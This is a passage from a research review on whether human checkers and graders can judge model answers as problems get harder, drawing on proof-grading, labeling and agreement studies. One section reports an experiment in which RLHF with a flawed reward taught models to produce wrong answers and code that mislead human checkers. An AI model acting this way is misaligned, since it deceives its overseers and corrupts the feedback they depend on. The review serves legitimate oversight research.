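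Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. The mathematicians largely agreed about typical proofs that used standard methods, but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one. They knew that many colleagues might not share their verdicts on these two. Such disagreement is hard to score as labeling error, because the mathematicians may have understood the argument equally well and applied different standards. A grading guide with a rule on whether visual arguments count as proofs would probably settle many such cases, but it would not help a grader who has missed a flaw.

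### Grading olympiad proofs

Graders of olympiad proofs seem to go wrong mainly by missing errors. The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 model-written proofs of 1,010 problems, mostly at high-school level. Its 13 judges, who had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked each proof correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who marked them independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions could not have prevented them.

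Dekoninck and colleagues turn the agreement rate into an error rate by assuming that the judges' mistakes are independent. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so if each is wrong with probability p,

0.904 = (1 - p)² + p²

and p is about 5%. Without that assumption, 5% is close to a minimum. The judges' average error rate equals half the disagreement rate, here 4.8%, plus the share of proofs on which both are wrong. If both had missed the flaw in a further 5% of proofs, the error rate would be about 10% and they would still have agreed 90.4% of the time.

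The 5% also combines two kinds of mistake: approving incorrect proofs and rejecting correct ones. Experts judged 57% of the corpus incorrect. If every disagreement came from a missed flaw and the judges' misses were independent, each judge would have approved about 9% of the incorrect proofs and rejected none of the correct ones. That would be worse for training than a 5% error rate in both directions, because a model could learn which flaws go unnoticed.

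The judges had help that a supervisor at the frontier wouldn't have. They saw official solutions where these existed, and they could decline to grade proofs that were too convoluted. After the first several hundred proofs, they also saw lists of possible flaws written by the model o4-mini. Dekoninck and colleagues checked that the lists had not made the judges agree more with o4-mini's verdicts. The lists could still have made two judges more likely to overlook the same flaw if o4-mini left it out.

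Partial credit leaves more room for disagreement. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade 48 of the altered solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time, were within one point of each other 85% of the time, and differed by at least three points on three solutions. Their weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76, higher than that of any of the 20 models.

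When experts graded another 50 flawed solutions, this time written by a model, they gave the same grade only 51% of the time but were never more than a point apart. Samples this small can't show how often experts disagree badly. The inserted errors matched particular deductions in the marking scheme, so they may be easier to grade than the mistakes models make on their own.

Other teams resolve grading disagreements through discussion. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a team of five experts double-graded over 40% of solutions and discussed any whose two grades differed by more than a point. Discussion improves the answer key, but only the grades from before it show how accurate one grader would have been alone. The experts expected small differences mainly on grades from 1 to 6, where they had to decide how serious a flaw was. *RefGrader* (2025)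 reports that models have the same weakness. They reliably flagged incorrect solutions, including subtly incorrect ones, but were poorly calibrated when assigning partial credit.

Strong models are about as good as people at pass/fail verdicts on proofs. GPT-5 matched the Open Proof Corpus labels 90.8% of the time, about as often as the human judges matched each other. Some of GPT-5's apparent errors will be correct verdicts on proofs that the human judge mislabeled. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that the best cheap open models do as well as frontier models on pass/fail agreement at 1–10% of the cost.

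There is much less evidence on how grading accuracy changes with difficulty. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares an automatic grader with human experts on 840 solutions by 14 models. The correlation between their average grades for each model was 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones, but with only 14 models the difference could easily be chance. Averaging also hides errors on individual proofs, and a grader that gave every proof one point too many would still have a correlation of 1. The developers recommend using the grader alongside human verification.

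### Research-level problems

At the research level, the evidence on grading consists mostly of individual cases, like the disputed First Proof verdicts. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) collects historical examples. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's last theorem contained an error that was later repaired. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was fatally flawed, although others later proved the theorem a different way. In another case, the author maintains that a proof is correct and a significant number of experts disagree. These examples show that expert readers can approve a wrong proof, but they don't establish how often this happens, because nobody knows how many undiscovered errors remain in published proofs.

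Problems with a final answer give better data. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems, from advanced undergraduate to research level, whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition in which eight teams of four or five people, drawn from exceptional undergraduates and subject experts, had 4.5 hours and internet access for 23 of the problems. The average team solved 19% of them, and 35% were solved by at least one team. The model o4-mini solved 22%.

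The average team's accuracy fell steeply on the harder problems. It solved about half of the eight problems that need at most an undergraduate background. Its overall score of 19% is between four and five of the 23 problems, so it can have solved hardly any of the other fifteen. Six of the eight easier problems and two of the fifteen harder ones were solved by at least one team.

Missing expertise and limited time explain part of the fall. No team had experts in all four of the advanced subjects, and participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on just one problem, their favourite. Epoch AI suggests a human baseline of 30–50% for the full benchmark, based partly on reweighting the competition results to match the benchmark's mix of difficulty. But the same reweighting predicts a score of 37% for o4-mini, which scored 19% on the full benchmark. The competition's easier problems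 may have been unusually easy for their tier, in which case the human estimate is also too high.

The answer key may also have been wrong for some of the problems that no team "solved." Epoch AI initially found errors in about one in twenty of the problems it reviewed a second time. According to the blog Digital Applied (2026), a later Epoch AI audit found small but critical errors in 42% of the original problems. On the corrected benchmark, Claude Fable 5 solved about 88% of the hardest tier.

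*Soohak* (2026) reports a similar result with different people. Five teams of five attempted 79 problems ranging from olympiad to research level, and together they solved no more than about half. The strongest team, made up of mathematics students with olympiad experience, beat a team of researchers with PhDs and a team that included two IMO gold medallists. So a supervisor's credentials are a poor guide to her accuracy on a mixed set of problems, and the teams' ranking might change with a different mix.

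### Machine-checked proofs

Most of these problems don't arise for a proof written in a language such as Lean, because a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The check works the same way whether a person would find the step obvious or baffling. It is also as reliable on a 200-step proof as on a ten-step one, whereas a referee who judges each step correctly 99.5% of the time gets every step right in 95% of ten-step proofs but in only 37% of 200-step proofs.

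Formal proof checking gives a dependable "correct" label, but a failed attempt at a formal proof doesn't show that the original argument was wrong, because the failure may have been in translating it. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four times as many university contest problems in ordinary language as the best formal system solved in Lean. Most of its correct proofs would therefore have had no formal label. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that translation is now a much smaller obstacle.

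The formal statement can still be wrong. *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (2024) notes that some of the recent IMO problems that AI systems had formally proved had simplified or erroneous statements. The proofs were valid, but not for the original problems. Checking a statement is usually far less work than checking its proof, and a statement need not get longer as the proof gets harder. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, takes only a few lines to state once the definitions are in place.

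People still have to do that check. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) had seven people translate six problems and their proofs into Lean, and three experienced Lean users grade the translations by hand. Only one of them graded each problem, so disagreement between graders can't be measured. The study used problems that varied in both mathematical difficulty and difficulty of formalization, because a problem that is easy to solve can be hard to formalize. Errors in formal labels may therefore depend more on how hard a statement is to formalize than on how hard it is to prove.

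## Experiments in which people check answers of graded difficulty

Outside formal mathematics, people who check a model's answer usually can't confirm their verdict with a program. To measure how the checkers' accuracy changes with difficulty, experimenters need answers they already know to be right or wrong and a difficulty measure that doesn't depend on the checkers' mistakes. They also have to count accepted wrong answers and rejected correct answers separately, because one may rise while the other stays level. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to this design.

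### Five tasks and two surveys

Zhou and colleagues ran 32 language models on five kinds of task. Within each task, they ranked the questions by a feature that predicts how hard people expect them to be. The scores in the last column estimate the percentage of ordinary people who would fail.

| Task | Difficulty measure | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers of up to 100 digits | digits carried | 24427 + 7120 | 35 |
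| Anagrams of 3 to 20 letters | letters | "ngiotuq" | 50 |
| City geography | how little known the city is | largest city within 98 km of Altea | 93 |
| Multiple-choice science | human ratings | speed of light in moving glass | 72 |
| Transforming text | word counts and amount of editing | shorten the keynotes in a conference agenda | 55 |

The scores come from the first of two surveys, S1, which recorded how hard participants expected the tasks to be and how hard they found them. In the second, S2, participants marked the models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. An avoidant output is a refusal, an excuse or a response that never reaches an answer.

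The dangerous error for a supervisor is marking a wrong answer correct. Zhou and colleagues looked for ranges of difficulty where people made this error rarely enough to use the models safely. They found one among easy additions and a wider one among anagrams. The other three tasks had no safe range, even among the easiest problems. According to Futurism, participants misjudged the answers between 10% and 40% of the time.

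People could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject answers to those questions more often. This is a serious failing, because the models made more mistakes on hard questions. Suppose checkers reject 30% of answers at every level, and the model is wrong on 20% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones. The checkers could catch every mistake on the easy questions, but they would accept wrong answers to at least 40% of the hard ones, even if they never rejected a correct answer.

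How often people accept wrong answers depends on how often the model is wrong as well as how well they check. If people miss half of all mistakes at every level, they will accept wrong answers on 10% of the easy questions and 35% of the hard ones, even though they are equally good at spotting mistakes on both. But such people would also reject more answers on the hard questions, and Zhou and colleagues' participants did not. Either they caught a smaller share of the mistakes on hard questions, or they rejected a smaller share of the correct answers, or their rejections had little to do with correctness. The study's conclusions are about accepted wrong answers, so it doesn't support the claim that rejections of correct answers rise with difficulty.

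Most participants were not experts, because Zhou and colleagues wanted to compare one population's expectations across all five tasks. This choice pushes some tasks to the top of the difficulty scale. The three published examples of city questions score between 92 and 99.9. Specialists might stay accurate on questions that this population finds nearly impossible.

The scores are also participants' estimates of how many people would fail, fitted with a two-parameter logistic function, the same S-shaped curve Birnbaum used. Zhou and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences. Because the fitting keeps the questions in order, respacing the scale would not remove a safe range at the easy end, but it would change how steep a decline looks.

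The models date from 2020 to 2023, and none used outside tools or the longer reasoning of newer systems. Even within that period the checkers' job changed, because the early models often produced something that wasn't an answer, while the later ones usually gave a plausible answer that might be wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but we can't tell from S2 whether the remaining mistakes are easier or harder to spot.

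Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, concludes in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that user supervision is not the solution, because people cannot recognise incorrect results at different levels of difficulty. Anagrams are an exception, which suggests that supervision might work for some tasks.

### Why long anagrams stay easy to check

One of the anagrams was "elmtweoascnednkg", with a difficulty score of 97. Its letters have about 1.7 trillion different orderings, but someone given the answer "acknowledgements" only has to recognise the word and check sixteen letters. As the number of letters increases, the number of possible orderings grows much faster than the work of checking. If a model gave the usual American spelling, "acknowledgments", the answer would be one letter short, but a quick reader might well accept it.

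The obvious way to check an addition is to redo it, and longer sums leave more room for slips. These slips would mostly make a checker reject correct sums, because she would accept a wrong sum only if her own mistake gave the same answer. The shortage of safe ranges beyond the easy additions therefore suggests that many participants skimmed the long sums instead of redoing them.

Checkers have no such shortcut for city questions. To confirm that a city is the largest within 98 km of Altea, a checker has to know about every other city in range, which means solving the original problem. The same is true of many of the graduate-level science questions.

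The difficulty scores measure how hard a question is to solve, so an anagram and an addition with the same score can differ greatly in how hard they are to check. A curve of checking accuracy against solving difficulty will be flat for some tasks and steep for others. To get one curve for verification, an experimenter would have to rank the answers by how hard they are to check, for example by how long a separate group of experts takes to find the mistakes.

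### Answers that a model has learned to make convincing

Checking can also get harder while the problem stays the same. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people checked a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve. The models were small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the design is unusually clear.

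In the reading task, 35 checkers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw a question with two possible answers, a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to check the choice. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues tried two rewards for the reading task, one modeled on human ratings of arguments about such passages and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies.

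| Task and reward | Checkers' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models barely got better at the tasks, but people approved more of their answers. Approvals rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three rows.

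Wen and colleagues focus on wrong answers that people accepted, but their totals can also be used to estimate how rejections of correct answers changed. Each additional wrong answer accepted adds one approval and one error, while each additional correct answer rejected removes one approval and adds one error. In programming, approvals and errors both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the new errors came from people accepting wrong programs. In reading with the general reward, rejections of correct answers fell by about one point. With the reward based on ratings of similar arguments, errors rose by 15.6 points but approvals by only 6.0, which implies that people accepted about 11 points more wrong answers and rejected about 5 points more correct ones. These estimates are approximate because they assume that the models' correctness didn't change.

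This is evidence of systematic error. After the model's training, the average checker accepted 65% or 70% of the wrong answers in the reading task, so some of those answers must have been more likely than not to fool a checker. A larger panel of similar people would have approved those answers more reliably. Between 71% and 90% of checkers, depending on the setting, made more errors after the training, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

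The checkers' mistakes in the programming task have a fairly clear explanation. Checkers mostly relied on two or three simple tests they wrote themselves, and training had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model's wrong programs tended to pass the checkers' tests too, although the model had no access to them. One of these programs passed only 27% of the full test suite. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% but failed the first test a checker wrote, so the worse program looked better. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, which led checkers to rely even more on testing.

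When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the larger increase came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### Judges who can't read the whole source

Most people need well over ten minutes to read a 5,000-token passage. The three-minute limit therefore simulates a lack of expertise, since the evidence exists but the judge doesn't have time to absorb it all. Two earlier experiments used the same idea to test whether arguments help judges.

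In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges had 90 seconds to read the material and, after it disappeared, 30 seconds to answer. On one subset of questions, they got 70.2% right with the passage alone, 74.0% when they also saw short extracts chosen to support each answer, and 71.2% when they saw the passage, the extracts and written arguments. The arguments don't seem to have helped judges beyond what the extracts did, and may have distracted them from the extracts.

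*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) began with a pilot in which judges first answered without the passage and with no time limit, then saw the passage for up to five minutes. The experimenters kept the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them five minutes per question in the main task. They also told the judges that abstaining was far better than answering wrongly. Counter-arguments didn't help this group either.

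Both experiments asked judges to choose between answers, so a judge who makes a mistake rejects a correct answer and accepts a wrong one. The experiments therefore can't show which of these errors becomes more common as questions get harder. Abstaining also complicates the count, because a judge who abstains on the hardest questions will look more accurate on the rest.

### When checking does worse than agreeing

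Most people who check a model's answers know something about its record, but the experiments so far mostly withheld this from participants. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was right most of the time but not always. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. They answered alone first and then talked to the model. They did not know that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four questions.

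People got 55% right alone and 71% after talking to the model. If they had simply copied its answers, they would have got 75%.

The two kinds of error explain the shortfall. Participants overturned 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers, leaving about 62% uncorrected. Their overall accuracy implies that they also abandoned roughly 100 of its 576 correct answers, or 18%. If the model had been right only half the time, the same error rates would have given participants about 60% accuracy, well above the 50% from copying its answers. Whether checking is worthwhile can therefore depend as much on the model's accuracy as on the checker's.

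Even the 72 corrections overstate people's skill, because in 20 of those conversations the model happened to argue for the correct answer this time. Recchia and colleagues attribute about 40 of the corrections to participants who got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several of its replies, or did both.

In *Confirmation Bias*, the conference version of the work, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) also reanalyzed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model beat both the model and unaided people. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. Participants did best when they didn't consult the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others. The message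 counts are weak evidence for this, because people presumably ask more about questions that confuse them, but the strategy would be sensible.

It would also stop working as questions get harder. Suppose a checker knows the answer to 60% of easy questions and 4% of hard ones, and copies a model that is right 75% of the time on the rest. Her accuracy is 90% on the easy questions and 76% on the hard ones. Her accuracy drops by only 14 points, but nearly all her labels on the hard questions are the model's own answers, so training the model on them would teach it almost nothing. Her mistakes would all be the model's, and other checkers who used the same strategy would repeat them.

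Stronger models may increase such deference even when they are wrong. Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which a model argued for an answer the experimenters had assigned. Judges agreed more often with stronger models and were less accurate as a result.

### Doubt without rejection

Some recent studies have asked people how much they trust answers to problems of different difficulty. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed 20 to 35 people in each of three waves, and 22% to 48% of participants called the AI's output completely correct on simple problems, compared with 16% to 36% on difficult problems and 5% to 18% on complex ones. The pilot study *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025) asked people whether they could verify the AI's answers. The share who thought they could fell from 86%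 on simple problems to 68% on difficult ones, a difference of four people out of 22.

These people became more doubtful as problems got harder, whereas Zhou and colleagues' participants did not reject more answers. Both can be true, because a person may hesitate to call an answer completely correct and still accept it. The surveys also measure opinions without comparing them with an answer key, so neither error rate can be calculated from them. If the AI's accuracy fell faster than people's trust, checkers would have accepted more wrong answers despite becoming more cautious.

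In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people rating model output had difficulty detecting logical contradictions and subtle biases. Fluent, natural wording seemed to influence their trust more than accuracy did, which would make wrong answers easier to accept. The study does not break this finding down by problem difficulty.

### Overconfidence on hard questions

Psychologists have long reported that people's confidence falls more slowly than their accuracy as questions get harder. In this hard-easy effect, people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. With two options, the switch typically happens at about 75% accuracy. A checker's mistakes would do less harm if her confidence fell as fast as her accuracy, because an experimenter could then discard or recheck the labels she doubted.

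*Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults* found the same pattern when people judged whether statements were true. Nurses also showed it in the clinical simulation in *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, and they got worse at telling their right judgments from their wrong ones as the cases became harder. The second problem matters more for supervision. An analyst can correct for a checker who reports 80% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time, but can't use her confidence to sort her labels if she reports 80% equally often when she is right and when she is wrong.

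However, *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) makes a strong statistical critique of the hard-easy effect, showing that it can appear without any flaw in people's judgment. Suppose someone has a 75% chance of being right on every question and always reports 75% confidence. By luck, she gets 16 out of 20 on one test and 14 out of 20 on another. She then seems underconfident on the first test, which looks easy, and overconfident on the second, which looks hard. Ranking problems by the labelers' own errors confuses luck with difficulty in the same way.

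The ends of the scale cause a second problem. On a two-option question, confidence runs from 50% to 100%, so someone who gets everything right can't be overconfident, and someone who is right half the time can't be underconfident. Random variation in reported confidence can only make the first person underconfident and the second overconfident, which again produces the effect.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, turns the first objection into a general result. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the proportion correct, so across a series of tests

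covariance of overconfidence and accuracy = covariance of confidence and accuracy - variance of accuracy

A negative value is a hard-easy effect. The value must be negative whenever confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Merkle shows that this condition holds for almost any realistic judge, including one who is perfectly calibrated on every question. The effect is therefore almost no evidence of how people form their confidence.

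The size of the effect can still be informative. In data from Juslin and colleagues' laboratory, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. After they corrected for luck and the ends of the scale, the rise was 2.0 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Experimenters who study supervisors can largely avoid the effects of luck by ranking questions by difficulty in advance and using several hundred at each level.

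Juslin and colleagues also attribute overconfidence to the choice of questions. Across 95 question sets that experimenters had selected, average confidence was 73% and accuracy was 64%. Across 35 sets drawn at random from a defined domain, such as all large German cities, the figures were 73% and 72%. Test-writers like questions with surprising answers, and on those a good rule of thumb gives the wrong answer. That explains the overconfidence, but anyone who supervises models on filtered question sets such as GPQA still has reason to worry about it.

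Another explanation is that the experimenter knows which questions are hard and the judge does not, as *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making* argues. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* gets the same effect by modeling a judge who weighs evidence rationally but is unsure how strong the signal is. Suppose a checker is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 55% on the other half, but can't tell them apart. Her best option is to report 75% confidence on every question. She is then perfectly calibrated overall but overconfident by 20 points on the hard half.

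None of this makes her labels on the hard half more accurate. An experimenter who kept every label given with at least 70% confidence would keep all of them, including the hard ones that are barely more accurate than guesses. The statistical objections weaken the case for a special mental bias, but they do much less to weaken the practical concern that confidence is a poor filter for hard problems.

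According to research reviewed in *From a Measure of Confidence*, people tend to be more confident in answers that most others also give, even when those answers are wrong. Discarding low-confidence labels may therefore remove scattered errors but leave errors that many people share.

### Time, pay, training and help

More time, better pay, training or help from a model could each reduce errors by the same amount at every level of difficulty, or mainly on easy or hard problems. The experiments on checking model answers did not test these remedies at different levels of difficulty, so they show at most whether average accuracy changed.

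Extra time helped people little. In *Single-Turn Debate*, raising an earlier time limit to 90 seconds brought only a very small gain in accuracy. Wen and colleagues' programming checkers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes. In Recchia and colleagues' main study, 106 people received 48 questions over several weeks, along with GPT-4's written answers, which they could research online. After their research, participants became more confident in the answers, even when they were wrong.

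There is little evidence on whether paying people makes them check answers more accurately. Recchia and colleagues told half the participants in their first study about a £6 bonus and found no significant effect on accuracy. But the bonus didn't directly reward right answers. Participants earned it only if another run of the model, shown their conversation with the model and told to imitate it, improved by ten percentage points on similar questions. Nobody earned it, though one person's conversations raised accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. A payment for each correct verdict might work better. Wen and colleagues rewarded correct verdicts, paying $3 instead of $1.50 in the reading task, but had no unpaid or flat-rate group for comparison.

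Wen and colleagues also trained their checkers on ten practice items and dropped those who were careless or blindly agreed with the model. They kept 35 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers. Those who remained still accepted far more wrong answers from the model after RLHF, so screening did not prevent the increase, although an unscreened group might have done even worse. Expertise probably helps more when the expert can test the answer, as the programmers in FindTheFlaws could but the clinician could not.

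Help from the model has had mixed results. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people who read arguments for both answers before the conversation were better at resisting the model when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but this difference was not significant, and their stated probabilities were less accurate. In the main study, GPT-4 gave half the participants research questions to help them check its answers, but these brought no overall advantage.

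In experiments reported by UC Irvine (2025), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording reflected the model's confidence. Such wording could make people's accuracy fall less on hard questions if the model is less confident on them, but it would not help where the model is confidently wrong.

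Tools and extra time probably have the best chance of changing the shape of the curve in tasks where checking is long but simple. A calculator would make a hundred-digit sum as easy to check as a two-digit one, and a table of city populations and distances would help in much the same way with the geography questions. But a non-expert given an extra hour to check a graduate chemistry problem may only find more reasons to believe the answer she was given.

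## Agreement among annotators and what it says about accuracy

The hardest problems often have no answer key, so researchers measure how often labelers agree with one another instead. This is easy because it requires only a second set of labels, but labelers agree when they make the same mistake as well as when they are right.

### Correcting for chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two labelers give the same label. Two people who mark proofs by tossing coins will agree half the time, so statisticians usually correct for luck:

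coefficient = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa, Fleiss's kappa and Gwet's AC1 share a formula that gives 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, but they estimate chance agreement differently.

Cohen's kappa compares two labelers and estimates chance agreement from how often each one uses each label. If one accepts 70% of proofs and the other 30%, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. Fleiss's kappa, which works for larger panels, averages agreement over all pairs of labelers and estimates chance agreement from their pooled labels. The pooled acceptance rate for these two labelers is 50%, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5², or 50%. Gwet's AC1 also uses pooled rates, but it multiplies each label's share by one minus that share, adds the results, and divides by the number of possible labels minus one. With two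 equally common labels, this also gives 50%. As one label becomes more common than the other, Gwet's estimate of chance agreement falls while Fleiss's rises.

The choice of agreement statistic matters a great deal when most items get the same label. Suppose two referees read 100 proofs. Both reject 90, both accept 2, and they disagree on the other 8, of which each accepts 4. They agree on 92% of the proofs. Cohen's and Fleiss's methods both estimate chance agreement at 89%, which gives a kappa of 0.29. Gwet's method estimates chance agreement at 11%, which gives an AC1 of 0.91. The same labels show poor agreement by kappa and excellent agreement by AC1, and neither statistic measures whether the referees are right.

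### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose two labelers answer yes/no questions, and "yes" is correct for half of them. Each labeler is right with probability p, whichever answer is correct, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 - p)²

Each says yes half the time, so all three coefficients put chance agreement at one half, and

kappa = (p² + (1 - p)² - 1/2) / (1/2) = 4p² - 4p + 1 = (2p - 1)²

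Agreement depends on how far accuracy is from 50%, not on whether it is above or below, so labelers who are right 80% of the time and labelers who are right 20% of the time have the same agreement, 68%, and the same kappa, 0.36. When Dekoninck and colleagues inferred a 5% error rate from their proof judges' agreement, the same equation allowed an error rate of 95%. They could rule out the higher rate because their judges were plainly competent, but it is harder to rule out for a panel working beyond its competence.

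| Accuracy of each labeler | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.36 |
| 65% | 54.5% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 35% | 54.5% | 0.09 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.36 |

If accuracy falls steadily with difficulty, as in the table, agreement falls to 50% and then rises again. An experimenter who had only the agreement figures might think that her labelers' accuracy had recovered on the hardest questions.

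More options help a little. With four options, labelers who are right 20% of the time agree on 25% of questions if they spread their mistakes evenly, and on 68% if they all make the same mistake. High agreement on such questions therefore rules out scattered guessing but not a shared error. Models seem prone to sharing errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that miss a question choose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

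The formula also fails when labelers share mistakes, because it assumes independent errors. Suppose two labelers both give the wrong answer on 40% of yes/no questions and are independently right 80% of the time on the rest. Each is 48% accurate, slightly worse than tossing a coin. They agree on all of the questions in the first group and on 68% of the others, for a total of 81% and a kappa of 0.62. An analyst who assumed that their errors were independent and that they were mostly right would estimate their accuracy at 89%.

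Mixing easy and hard questions also makes the formula overestimate accuracy, but by less. If labelers are right 95% of the time on half the questions and 65% on the rest, they agree on 72.5% of all the questions. The formula then gives an accuracy of 83.5%, when the true figure is 80%.

### Sentences that everybody misread

Yang and colleagues compared agreement with difficulty in medical abstracts. Their difficulty scores, which rise as lay workers' markings depart from the reference markings, had correlations with agreement among the workers of only 0.34, 0.30 and 0.31 for passages on a trial's participants, treatments and outcomes. Agreement therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the difficulty scores.

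Some of the gap probably arises because workers miss the same passages. Compared with experts, the workers rarely marked the wrong text but often missed passages. If every worker misses a passage, they agree completely, but the sentence containing it gets the maximum difficulty score.

Noise in the scores also partly explains the low correlations, because the reference for these sentences came from a tagging model rather than from experts. Where Yang and colleagues had both references, scores based on the model correlated with scores based on experts at 0.57 to 0.71. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to agreement, dividing the low correlations by these figures corrects for the noise and raises them to about 0.4 to 0.6. Agreement would then be a moderate guide to difficulty, but not one to rely on for a single sentence.

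The difficulty scores were also more useful in training than the agreement scores. When Yang and colleagues weighted training sentences by predicted difficulty, their tagging model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly marked text, rose by 2.8 to 4.8 points. Weighting by predicted agreement raised it by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

As expected, medical experts agreed with each other more than lay workers did. Correlations between pairs of experts averaged 0.57 to 0.74, compared with 0.41 to 0.52 for pairs of lay workers. When people reach the same answer because of what they know, a more knowledgeable group will agree more.

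### A hundred labels per question

With two or three labels on each question, it is hard to tell whether annotators disagreed by chance or because the question divides people. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels on each of 4,645 questions from existing datasets and called the result ChaosNLI. For most of the questions, people read a short context and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

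When Nie and colleagues relabeled questions from two datasets, the new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI questions and 32% of the MNLI questions. These rates are high because the researchers chose questions on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The changed labels make up about 4% of the complete SNLI set and 5% of the complete MNLI set, although relabeling the rest would presumably have changed a few more.

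Two of their examples show why it matters how the 100 labels split. In one, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators called this definitely correct, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neither", since people can wear headphones in silence. The original majority seems to have been wrong. Five people drawn from the new annotators would produce that majority only about three times in a thousand, but the original set had about 10,000 questions, so a few such accidents should happen. In the other example, a person glides under a huge parachute, and the statement is that they are "falling to safety". The new labels split 50 to 50 between "definitely correct" and "neither", and collecting more would not settle which label is right.

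Splits like this are stable. Nie and colleagues had a separate group of people provide another 100 labels for each of 200 questions per source. The two groups' majorities matched on 94% of the SNLI questions and 86% of the MNLI ones, while the five-person majorities matched the second group's on only 78% and 66%. A large panel therefore gives a repeatable answer even on contested questions, but two large panels with the same misconception would also agree.

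Screening workers makes this worse. Nie and colleagues tested workers on questions that more than 95% of an earlier group had answered the same way, and blocked those who scored below 75%. This is a sensible way to remove careless workers, but on hard material it could also remove the few who notice that the majority is wrong.

ChaosNLI also has 1,532 questions that Nie and colleagues did not select for disagreement. Each asks which of two events better explains how a short story got from its beginning to its end. On most of these questions, people either nearly all agreed or were heavily divided. This may not mean there are two distinct types of question, because much of the bunching at the divided end could come from how Nie and colleagues measured disagreement. They used entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50/50 split and still 0.88 bits for a 70/30 split.

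### One right answer or several

Annotators may disagree because a question with one right answer is hard, or because reasonable people differ on the answer. Counting the minority as mistaken makes sense only in the first case. For example, one debate viewer tweeted that Donald Trump had called for law and order right after defending not paying his workers. A careful reader could defend labeling this tweet as either a statement of fact or a negative opinion, but Räbiger and colleagues counted disagreement over such choices as a sign of difficulty.

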